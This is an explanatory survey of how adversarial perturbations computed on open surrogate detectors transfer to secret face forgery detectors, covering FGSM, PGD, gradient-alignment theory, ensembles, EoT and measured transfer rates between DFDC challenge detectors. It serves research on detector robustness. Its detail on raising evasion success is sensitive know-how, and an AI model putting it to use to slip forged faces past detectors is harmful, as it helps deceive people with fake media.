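# Transfer of adversarial examples between face forgery detectors

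## Face forgery detectors and attacks through a surrogate

A face forgery detector is a program that labels an image or video of a face as real or fake. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled examples. As with other image classifiers, tiny, carefully computed changes to the pixels of a fake can often make a detector label it real, even though a person sees no difference.

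Computing an adversarial change to an image normally requires access to the inside of the detector's network, which whoever runs the detector can keep secret. But an attacker can compute the change on a surrogate, another detector whose network is open to inspection, and hope that it also works on the secret one. Reported success rates vary widely. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) measured an average of 7% for one attack across 60 detectors, while *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reported 90% for a different attack across five. Much of that gap comes from how the two groups set up their tests, and understanding those set-ups requires knowing how a detector processes an image before classifying it.

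### From video to verdict

Most detectors process video one frame at a time. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020) describes the pipeline that the top five entries in Facebook's DeepFake Detection Challenge all used. A face tracker finds the face in each frame. The detector crops and resizes the face, normalises the pixel values and passes the result to a convolutional network, which scores the frame. The detector then combines the scores of some or all frames into one label for the video.

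The cropping steps are now fairly standard. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) lists them: take 32 evenly spaced frames, find the largest face in each, align it using facial landmarks, draw a box around it, enlarge the box by a factor of 1.3, and shrink the contents to 224×224 pixels. Other set-ups use 256×256 or a different method of finding faces. Researchers crop because networks did better on face crops than on whole frames in earlier work cited by *Investigating the Impact of Pre-processing and Prediction Aggregation* (2020). Each crop and resize also alters the pixel changes an attacker has computed before they reach the network.

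The network's main part is the backbone, which turns the crop into features. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 15 detectors in one software package and sorts them into three types. Naive detectors consist of little more than a backbone. Spatial detectors add a purpose-built component, such as one that looks for the seam where a pasted face meets the original picture. Frequency detectors work on the image's frequency spectrum or its fine-grained noise. The detectors are less varied than these types imply, because eight of the 15 use the same backbone, a convolutional network called Xception. Most backbones are also pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, before being trained on forgeries. More recent studies add vision transformers, a newer family of image networks.

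A detector outputs a score, usually the estimated probability that the face is fake. An image counts as fake if its score is at or above a chosen threshold, and as real otherwise. Mamede and colleagues set each detector's threshold where it gave the best balance between catching fakes and passing real images on held-out data. Videos are commonly scored by averaging the scores of 32 frames.

Because the threshold is a choice, many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Some papers compute it over frames and others over videos, which Yan and colleagues identify as a source of unfair comparisons.

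### Kinds of forgery and the standard datasets

*DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides face forgeries into four kinds. A face swap puts one person's identity into footage of another. Reenactment keeps the identity but changes the expression, mouth or head pose to follow someone else's. Whole-face synthesis generates a person who does not exist, and face editing changes an attribute of a real face, such as age or apparent gender.

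Different kinds of forgery leave different traces, and so do different methods within a kind. Older face swaps blend a generated face back into the original frame, which leaves a seam. Several newer ones, such as SimSwap, generate the whole picture, including the background, so they leave no seam for detectors that rely on one.

Four datasets come up again and again. The counts are from the comparison table in *DF40*:

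- **FaceForensics++** has about 4,000 fake videos from two swap and two reenactment methods, and is the usual training set.
- **Celeb-DF** has 5,639 face-swap videos from a single method. Researchers mostly use it to test detectors on unfamiliar data.
- **DFDC**, the dataset of the Facebook challenge, has more than 100,000 fake videos from eight methods.
- **DF40** covers 40 methods: 10 for swaps, 13 for reenactment, 12 for whole-face synthesis and 5 for editing.

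These collections are now dated. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, on clips of people speaking in public from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 for the same detectors on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 successor to Celeb-DF. An attacker with a current video generator may therefore not need to compute any pixel changes to get past such a detector. The transfer studies mostly use older forgeries, and they measure how much an attack adds when the detector would otherwise have caught the fake.

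### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. The change itself is the perturbation. To keep it hard to see, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

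max |x′ − x| ≤ ε, taken over all pixel values.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attack raise or lower each value by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Mamede and colleagues used 8/255, Serrano and colleagues used 9/255, and Neekhara and colleagues allowed up to 16/255 when they attacked each frame separately.

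The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Training a network involves a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would make the loss grow. FGSM computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

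x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

For a fake image, a larger loss means a lower fake score. The change to each value is tiny, but a 224×224 colour crop has 150,528 values, and all the changes increase the loss.

FGSM relies on one gradient, but the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes several smaller steps. After each step, it computes a new gradient and moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard strong attack. Serrano and colleagues used four steps of 4/255 each within their budget of 9/255. When the attacked detector also supplied the gradients, PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time and FGSM 71.7%, averaged over five detectors.

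### The surrogate and the target

Both methods need gradients, and a secret detector does not give them out. The attack through a surrogate gets around this in three steps:

1. The attacker obtains a surrogate, either by downloading a published detector or by training one on public data.
2. Using the surrogate's gradients, the attacker computes a perturbation that makes the surrogate label the fake as real.
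3. The attacker submits the altered image to the target, which crops, resizes and scores it with its own pipeline.

If the target also misclassifies the example, the example has transferred. The usual short explanation is that networks trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries. Step 2 hardly ever fails. Both attacks that Mamede and colleagues tried succeeded against their surrogates more than 99% of the time, so nearly all the uncertainty is in step 3.

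An attacker also has reason to aim for a mistake that the classifier makes with high confidence. Biggio, Corona and colleagues recommended this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, originally 2013), because a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little.

How much the attacker knows about the target, or can get out of it, varies a lot between studies:

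| Level of access | What the attacker has |
| --- | --- |
| White-box | The target's architecture, weights and gradients |
| Gray-box | Part of this, such as the type of network but not its weights |
| Black-box, no queries | Nothing from the target while computing the perturbation |
| Black-box, scores returned | A numerical score for each image submitted |
| Black-box, verdicts only | "Real" or "fake" for each image submitted |

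The gray-box row corresponds to what Biggio and colleagues called limited knowledge. Their attacker knows the type of classifier and how it represents its inputs, but has neither the trained model nor its training data, and so trains a surrogate on similar data. An attack can also combine levels. Biggio and colleagues noted that an attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to label the surrogate's training data, which should make the surrogate a closer copy.

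Attacks that work directly from a detector's scores or verdicts usually need a large number of queries, and an operator can limit queries and withhold scores, as Neekhara and colleagues observed. A transfer attack can work with a single submission, which is the main reason researchers treat it as the realistic threat to a secret detector.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the target gets wrong. Mamede and colleagues count only fakes that the target caught in the first place:

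ASR = (fakes caught before the attack but labelled real after it) ÷ (fakes caught before the attack).

The choice of denominator changes the ASR. Suppose a target catches 800 of 1,000 fakes, and 200 of those 800 get through after the attack. By this formula, the ASR is 200/800, or 25%. If every attacked fake labeled "real" counts, and the 200 original misses still get through, the figure is 400/1,000, or 40%, but the target had already missed half of those 400 before the attack.

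Studies also differ in which direction of error they count. Mamede and colleagues attacked only fakes. Neekhara and colleagues attacked 100 fake and 100 real videos and counted a flipped label either way as a success. The two errors do different damage. A fake that passes as real can spread a false story, and the detector's result may even add to its credibility. When a detector labels a real video fake, the person in it can deny something that actually happened. A platform that screens profile photos will worry mostly about fakes getting through, but for a newsroom checking footage of a crime, the opposite error could be just as bad. Neither can work out the error rate it needs from a single ASR that pools both directions.

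### From image classifiers to fake-image detectors

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", also reported that they transfer between models. The team computed examples on several small classifiers of handwritten digits and tested them on the others. Between two networks that differed only in the size of their layers, 6.6% of examples transferred in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Larger random noise fooled neither network. Across all pairs, the rate ranged from 2% to 87%, and results still vary widely today. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast method of generating examples, so such experiments took little computation.

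*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) extended adversarial attacks to forgery detection, targeting a detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had just published. The detector was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on real images and fakes from a generator called ProGAN. It also recognised images from many other generators and withstood blurring and JPEG compression.

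With full access to the detector, Carlini and Farid changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Altering 1% of the pixels made the detector classify half of the fakes as real, and altering 11% did so for nearly all of them. Making it classify real images as fake was harder, and required altering almost 7% of the pixels to succeed on half of them.

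To test transfer, Carlini and Farid trained their own surrogate, a ResNet-18 that was smaller than the target detector and not pretrained. Its AUC was 0.85, against the target's 0.96. They computed perturbations of at most 1/255 on the surrogate and passed the same perturbed images to the target, whose AUC dropped to 0.22. This means the target scored a fake above a real image in only 22% of pairs, which is worse than chance. They concluded that withholding a detector's details is a weak defence.

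The result is striking, but it covers only one surrogate and one target, and the two were similar, both ResNets trained on ProGAN images. Carlini and Farid called the test black-box, but they assumed that the attacker knows the general type of detector, which is closer to gray-box in the table above. The target also detected synthetic images of all kinds, not just faces, with no face tracking or cropping beforehand to disturb the perturbation. A fall in AUC doesn't convert into an ASR, so the result can't be compared with the 7% and 90% from 2026.

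Carlini and Farid also pointed out that many attackers wouldn't bother with adversarial examples. Someone who needs a face for a bogus profile doesn't care which face it is. If a detector catches 90% of fake faces, an attacker who uploads ten different ones will get one through on average.

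## Theory: why a perturbation made for one network can fool another

The idea that networks trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries is too vague to predict which perturbations will transfer. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) made it precise enough to use in calculations, with little more than the gradients of the two networks.

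### Gradient size and alignment

Write g for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and ĝ for the surrogate's. If an attacker adds a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by roughly the change to each pixel value times the gradient there, added up over all pixel values:

change in the target's loss ≈ δ · g = δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …

This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear around the original image. Demontis and colleagues use the negative of the correct label's score as the loss, so for a fake image, any rise in the loss is an equal fall in the fake score.

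The attacker can't see g, and so picks the δ that does the most damage to the surrogate. What that is depends on the kind of budget. With a budget on total change (L2), the squares of all the changes may add up to at most ε². The best use of it is to move the image straight along the surrogate's gradient, so δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂, where ‖ĝ‖₂ is the gradient's length. Substituting this into the formula above gives

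damage to the target ≈ ε · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the target's gradient, ‖g‖₂, sets how much harm any perturbation of this size could do. A white-box attacker would get all of it, and cos θ is the fraction that carries over from the surrogate. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the perturbation makes the target more confident that the image is fake.

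Forgery studies mostly use a budget on each pixel value (L∞). The best perturbation then moves every value by the full ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, which is what FGSM does:

damage to the target ≈ ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ ≤ ε · ‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. Alignment is now a matter of signs. A pixel value adds to the damage if the two gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts from it if they don't.

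Even weak alignment can be enough to fool the target. Suppose all the entries of g are the same size and the signs agree on 55% of pixel values. The perturbation then does 10% of the white-box damage to the target. If the white-box damage would be 20 times the amount needed to cross the threshold, 10% of it is still twice that amount. This is a good reason to aim for high-confidence mistakes, as Biggio and colleagues recommended. By contrast, the signs of random noise match the target's only about half the time, so its contributions mostly cancel. That fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that larger random noise fooled neither of their networks.

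### One-way transfer with three pixels

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, score an image with only three pixel values. The gradient of A's fake score is (3, −1, 2), and the gradient of B's is (1, 2, 2). Both detectors classify the image as fake by a margin of 0.3, and the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε = 0.1. To lower a detector's fake score, the attacker moves each value against the sign of that detector's gradient.

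| Perturbation made on | Change to the pixel values | Fall in A's score | Fall in B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.1 |
| B | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

The perturbation made on A fools A easily, but B still classifies the image as fake by a margin of 0.2. The perturbation made on B fools both detectors, so examples transfer from B to A but not from A to B.

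The middle pixel is the problem. An attack on A changes that pixel by the full 0.1 even though A hardly depends on it, while B depends on it heavily in the opposite direction.

The asymmetry remains under a budget on total change. The cosine between the two detectors' gradients is about 0.45 whichever one is the surrogate, but A's gradient is longer, so A's score falls further. With a total budget of 0.2, a perturbation made on A lowers B's score by 0.27, which is less than the margin of 0.3, while one made on B lowers A's score by 0.33, which exceeds it.

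Asymmetry like this also occurs in practice. Szegedy and colleagues saw it between two of their digit classifiers, and researchers have since measured one-way transfer between complete forgery detectors. The asymmetry seems to depend on the particular pair of models, since Mamede and colleagues found no architecture family or type of pretraining that was consistently the better surrogate.

### Variability of the surrogate's loss

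The calculation so far takes the surrogate's gradient as given. But if the attacker had trained the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data, its loss would have come out somewhat differently. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the surrogate's loss ℓ̂ at a given image, across different training sets:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])².

When V is large, an attack may climb to a peak that exists only in this surrogate's loss. The resulting example can fail even against a network of the same type trained on other data.

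They tested all three quantities on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. For the digits, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They built most types of classifier in a simpler and a more complex version, mainly by varying regularisation, a training penalty that discourages complicated solutions. Within each type, the simpler targets had smaller gradients and withstood attacks better. Simpler surrogates had less variable losses, and their examples transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Transferred examples also kept more of the white-box damage when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned.

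Gradient size ranks models by vulnerability only within the same type. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The neural networks in the digit test had only two layers of 50 neurons each. Demontis and colleagues used faces only to study poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

The advice to use a simple surrogate held up less well on commercial systems. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, using surrogates that included ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. They found that a surrogate of intermediate depth could outperform both shallower and deeper ones. Mao and colleagues define complexity by the number of layers and parameters, whereas Demontis and colleagues define it by gradients and the variability of the loss,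 so the result doesn't cleanly refute the earlier advice. But it does show that the smallest available network may not be the best surrogate.

### Shared features

None of this explains why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks learn the same fragile patterns from their data.

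"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust if it doesn't. Non-robust features help a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label by making changes that people don't notice.

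Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use both robust and non-robust features. Two networks trained on similar data will probably find many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both networks.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They labelled each image with that class and trained a new network on the relabelled images. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

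A little of that accuracy could come from visible features that happen to match the new labels. But in another version of the experiment, where the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, the network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help classify real images.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a relabelled set of this kind, made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. Five architectures aren't many, but the pattern is what one would expect if shared features cause transfer.

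They don't rule out other causes of adversarial examples. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately constructed perturbations that don't transfer. Networks couldn't learn to classify from these perturbations, which again suggests that transfer is linked to useful features.

Forgery detectors look like good candidates for this kind of sharing because many of them learn from the same four forgery methods in FaceForensics++, and the traces they rely on can be too faint for people to notice. A faint trace is probably easy to disturb with a small perturbation. This is an inference from how researchers build detectors, because Ilyas and colleagues studied images of everyday objects.

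The training method may matter more for transfer than the architecture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, for example by filling in hidden parts of images. Adversarial examples transferred well among three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

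This gives an attacker a reason to match the target's pretraining as well as its architecture. Mamede and colleagues found more transfer between detectors with the same pretraining, although both kinds of pretraining they compared used labels.

### Smooth surrogates and similar surrogates

An attacker can't measure how well a surrogate aligns with a secret target, but can choose how to train the surrogate. The results on digits and malware suggest making the surrogate as smooth as possible, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that smoothing helps only up to a point.

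They started from a known puzzle. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget turns a network into a better surrogate than standard training does, but as the budget grows, the benefit shrinks and then reverses. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues looked at two properties together:

- **Smoothness** describes how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, with smaller values meaning a smoother network. In a smooth network, the gradient at the original image is still a good guide after several steps of an attack.
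- **Gradient similarity** is the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, the same cos θ as above.

They derived a lower bound on the probability of transfer. For an accurate surrogate and an effective attack, it has the form

probability of transfer ≥ C − k√(1 − S),

where S is the lowest gradient similarity across the data, and C and k are positive. A smoother surrogate raises C, and a more similar one shrinks the term subtracted from it.

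Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but less similar to the target. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with increasing budgets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small dataset drawn from ImageNet. Smoothness improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while similarity kept falling, so a little adversarial training helps transfer more than a lot.

They suspect that similarity falls because adversarial examples don't look like natural data to a network, so a surrogate trained on them has in effect learned from a different dataset than the target. Other changes to the training data had a similar effect. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, examples from a standard surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time. The rate was 19.5% when the surrogate was trained with heavy use of CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. A surrogate trained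 with a combination of methods chosen to improve both smoothness and similarity reached 98.6%.

If the same holds for forgery detectors, the defender's data augmentation could affect transfer as much as the choice of network. Detectors are often trained on blurred and compressed images, and an attacker may not know which settings the defender used.

More recent work also supports using robust surrogates, but attributes their advantage to the features they use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates worked across diverse families of image classifiers, while those from standard surrogates worked well mainly on targets with closely related architectures. An analysis of which parts of the image influenced each decision suggested that adversarially trained surrogates rely on more general features, which other networks are likely to use too.

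### Averaging over surrogates and transformations

A perturbation computed on one network exploits both the quirks of that network and the features that network shares with others. Averaging is a way to remove the influence of the quirks.

Suppose that every detector's gradient is the sum of two equally long parts, one shared by all detectors and one specific to that detector, and that all these parts are orthogonal to each other. The cosine between any two detectors' gradients is then 0.5. If an attacker averages the gradients of four surrogates, the shared part is unchanged and the specific parts average to a vector half as long as each of them. The cosine with a fifth, unseen detector rises to 0.63. Even with an unlimited number of surrogates it would only approach 0.71, because the target's specific part is orthogonal to every surrogate's gradient.

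The gain from averaging depends on the surrogates having different quirks. Four detectors built on the same backbone may share most of their quirks, in which case averaging would remove very few of them.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, developed this idea using learning theory. A network trained on too few images can fit them perfectly and fail on new ones. In the same way, a perturbation computed on too few surrogates can fool all of them and fail on a new target. They define the transferability error as the gap between the average loss that an adversarial example causes across a whole population of networks and the highest average loss that any permitted example could cause. When the loss is the squared error of the prediction, this works out as

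transferability error = constant − vulnerability − diversity.

Vulnerability is the loss of the population's average prediction on the example, and diversity is the variance of the individual predictions. An attacker therefore wants surrogates that are effective and different from one another, but can't maximise both at once. For simple fully connected networks, part of the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates. Experiments with 54 models supported the theory.

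The result applies to targets from the same population as the surrogates. It gives much less reason to expect transfer to a detector that works on an unusual principle.

Expectation over transformation (EoT) applies the same averaging to the image. The target's cropping and resizing slightly shift or rescale the perturbation. For example, a surrogate's gradient might alternate between +1 and −1 along each row of pixels. A matching perturbation aligns perfectly with an identical target, but if the target's crop starts one pixel further left, every sign is wrong and the perturbation raises the fake score. Averaging over random shifts cancels fine patterns like this and leaves broader ones, which a small shift barely changes.

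Mamede and colleagues used a version of EoT that looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

average over T of max(m(T(x + δ)) + κ, 0).

Here T is a random transformation that combines a small rotation, shift and rescaling with noise, and m is how far the surrogate's score lies above its threshold, in log-odds. With κ set to 1, the attack continues until the score is well below the threshold.

Averaging over transformations doesn't help every surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measured gradient alignment between ImageNet classifiers on 500 images, with and without random resizing during the attack. Resizing helped standard surrogates by moving their gradients closer to the targets', but it moved the gradients of robust surrogates further away and reduced transfer. Perhaps robust surrogates have fewer quirks to average out.

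### Limits of the linear account

The formulas for damage use gradients at the original image, but PGD and similar attacks take many steps, and both networks' gradients change along the way. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tracked the cosine between the two gradients for pairs of networks during such an attack, and found that the gradients tended to become less aligned after some initial steps. They attribute this to the surrogate's predictions usually becoming wrong sooner, and more severely, than the target's. As the predictions diverge, so do the gradients, and each further step works less well against the target.

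*The Scissors Effect* reports that alignment at the original image had almost no association with whether random resizing changed the outcome for that image. When alignment was instead averaged over the ten steps of the attack, resizing moved it in the same direction as the success rate in all eight pairs of networks tested. So alignment still seems to matter, but measuring it only at the start can be misleading.

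Theory can also give an upper bound on transfer under narrow conditions. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates a 2021 bound by Yang and colleagues, which depends on the smoothness of the two networks, the size of their gradients and the similarity between them. The bound applies only when the perturbation budget is small enough relative to these quantities, so a defender can't assume it covers a budget such as 8/255 without measuring the networks involved.

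Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives two forgery detectors similar sensitivities to small changes, and that shared training data leads them to learn overlapping features. They inferred this from success rates and did not measure gradients or features directly. No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have made those measurements for forgery detectors, so the theory rests mostly on work with classifiers for digits, malware and everyday objects.

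Anyone with access to a set of detectors could easily test whether the pairs with the best aligned gradients also have the highest transfer rates. Demontis and colleagues point out that gradient alignment is very fast to compute because it doesn't require running an attack.

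## Tests on complete detection systems

The theory compares two networks that receive the same pixels. In complete detectors, the networks receive different pixels because each detector finds, crops and resizes the face in its own way before its network scores it. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups measured how often adversarial examples still transferred between detectors from the research literature and from competitions.

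### Four detectors from the Facebook challenge

Neekhara and colleagues took four detectors from the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge. Selim Seferbekov's winning entry uses EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, as its backbone and locates faces with MTCNN. NTech Lab's detector has the same backbone but locates faces with DSFD. The other two detectors come from Team WM. One is built on Xception and the other on the smaller EfficientNet-B3, and both locate faces with RetinaFace. On the competition's test set, the four detectors had nearly equal AUCs, from 0.717 to 0.724.

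The attack covered 100 fake and 100 real videos, 30,300 frames in all. For each frame, Neekhara and colleagues took repeated gradient steps within a budget of 16/255 until the surrogate gave the wrong label a score above 0.99. They then repeated the attack with EoT, averaging over random shifts of up to 20 pixels, added noise, and shrinking the image by a factor of two to five before enlarging it again.

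Each cell below gives the success rate of the plain attack, then the rate with EoT. The second column is the largest change to any pixel value in a frame, averaged over frames, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Surrogate | Size of change | Seferbekov B7 | NTech Lab B7 | WM Xception | WM B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seferbekov B7 | 0.007 → 0.010 | 100% | 59.5% → 89.0% | 57.0% → 72.5% | 38.5% → 62.0% |
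| NTech Lab B7 | 0.013 → 0.018 | 94.0% → 99.0% | 100% | 66.5% → 72.0% | 49.5% → 76.5% |
| WM Xception | 0.006 → 0.018 | 13.0% → 49.0% | 12.5% → 33.5% | 100% | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| WM B3 | 0.005 → 0.008 | 21.0% → 46.5% | 15.5% → 35.0% | 22.0% → 47.5% | 100% |

EoT raised the average success rate across the 12 pairs of different detectors from 38% to 61%. Every pair improved, including those that started near 12%.

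Neekhara and colleagues concluded that examples transfer best between detectors with the same architecture. With EoT, examples from each B7 detector fooled the other B7 more often than they fooled either of Team WM's detectors. The results of the plain attack support the conclusion less strongly. Examples from Seferbekov's detector fooled NTech Lab's B7 59.5% of the time and Team WM's Xception 57.0%, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points. NTech Lab's detector may simply be harder to fool, since it was the one fooled least often by EoT examples from Team WM's two detectors.

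### How cropping and resizing block transfer

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), the attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate's face crop, then pastes the altered face back into the same box in the original frame. The target uses its own box to crop the face. If that box is larger, it includes a border of unaltered pixels, so the perturbed face fills less of the target's input than it did of the surrogate's.

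Resizing can weaken a perturbation even more. A perturbation might add 4 to one column of pixels, subtract 4 from the next, and so on across the face. A target that halves the width of the crop by averaging each pair of neighbouring columns would remove it completely. The broader patterns that EoT tends to produce mostly survive.

Image processing can weaken an attack even when the network stays the same. Hussain and colleagues attacked an Xception detector on FaceForensics++ and tested the results on that same detector. The plain attack fooled it on 99.9% of frames in uncompressed video but on only 58.5% after JPEG compression of each frame. With EoT, the figure after compression was about 98%. For MesoNet, a much smaller detector, the plain attack's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 92.7%. The DFDC transfer rates in the table are for uncompressed video, so they would probably be somewhat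 lower on a platform that compresses all uploads.

Different crops can't be the only barrier to transfer, because Team WM's two detectors use the same face finder and the plain attack still transferred between them only 12.0% of the time in one direction and 22.0% in the other. Neekhara and colleagues also cite differences in data augmentation during training, which can make one detector more sensitive than another to the same perturbation.

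Before running any attacks, the team plotted which pixels most influenced the detectors' decisions. The detectors relied on similar regions, such as the edges of the face, the eyes, the lips and the teeth, which led the team to expect adversarial examples to transfer between them. But two detectors can both depend on the mouth and still respond in opposite directions to a change there. The plots leave out negative gradients, so they can't show whether the detectors' gradients align.

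### Did the best surrogate just make bigger changes?

NTech Lab's detector was the best surrogate in the plain attack. Examples made against it fooled the other three detectors 70% of the time on average. They also had the largest perturbations, at 0.013 against 0.005 to 0.007 for the other surrogates, because the attack stopped once the surrogate was confidently wrong, and a surrogate that was harder to fool needed a larger perturbation. All the perturbations were far below the permitted 0.063.

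Neekhara and colleagues take the larger perturbation as a sign that NTech Lab's detector is more robust. That would fit the later finding that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on somewhat robust surrogates. But in the linear approximation, doubling a perturbation also roughly doubles its effect on the target, whichever surrogate it came from. The plain attack therefore can't show whether the surrogate's robustness or the perturbation's size explains the transfer.

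The same problem affects the comparison between the plain attack and EoT. The average perturbation grew from 0.0077 to 0.0135 with EoT, so some of the improvement may come from larger perturbations rather than better ones.

Perturbation size does not fully explain the success rates, however. With EoT, the perturbations from Team WM's Xception and NTech Lab's detector were equally large, at 0.018, but Xception's succeeded on 33.5% to 49.0% of videos and NTech Lab's on 72.0% to 99.0%. Seferbekov's detector was also a better surrogate than Xception, although its perturbations were only a little over half as large.

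Another of the team's experiments used the same maximum change, 40/255, for every surrogate. It tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to every frame of any video. Neekhara and colleagues trained these patterns on 100 separate videos, one pattern for each direction of error. NTech Lab's detector again had the highest average success rate on the other three detectors, at 84%, followed by Seferbekov's at 76%, Team WM's B3 at 59% and Xception at 53%. NTech Lab's detector was therefore a good surrogate even without larger perturbations, although its lead was smaller.

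Universal perturbations also lower the skill an attacker needs, because one person can compute a pattern and others can add it to their videos. The change, at 40/255, is easier to see than in the frame-by-frame attacks. Transfer was still uneven, as the pattern made on Team WM's Xception fooled Seferbekov's detector 77.5% of the time but Team WM's own B3 only 20.0%.

### One-way transfer and the direction of error

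Wang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Matters*, removed some of the differences between systems by training seven published detector designs on the same images. Six were neural networks, and the seventh used hand-designed colour statistics. All seven worked with whole 128×128 images, so differences in cropping could not affect the results. The team ran the experiment twice, once with fake faces generated by StyleGAN and once with fakes from its successor, StyleGAN2. They measured an attack's success by how much it reduced the percentage of fakes that a detector caught.

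Most of the published figures are for one surrogate, a network that filters the image for fine detail before classifying it. FGSM examples from this network reduced the performance of a detector built on AlexNet, an early general-purpose image network, by 58.9 percentage points on the StyleGAN data and 94.6 points on the StyleGAN2 data. Wang and colleagues report that examples made on AlexNet hardly transferred to the surrogate. They suspect that differences in the networks' depth and components are responsible, but they didn't test this.

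Transfer could depend as much on the fakes as on the target. One of the seven detectors was the ResNet-50 design by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues that Carlini and Farid had attacked. FGSM examples from the same surrogate architecture lowered its score by 72.5 points on the StyleGAN data but only 2.6 on the StyleGAN2 data, despite a slightly larger perturbation budget on the latter. The transfer rate between two architectures can therefore fall sharply when both are retrained on different fakes.

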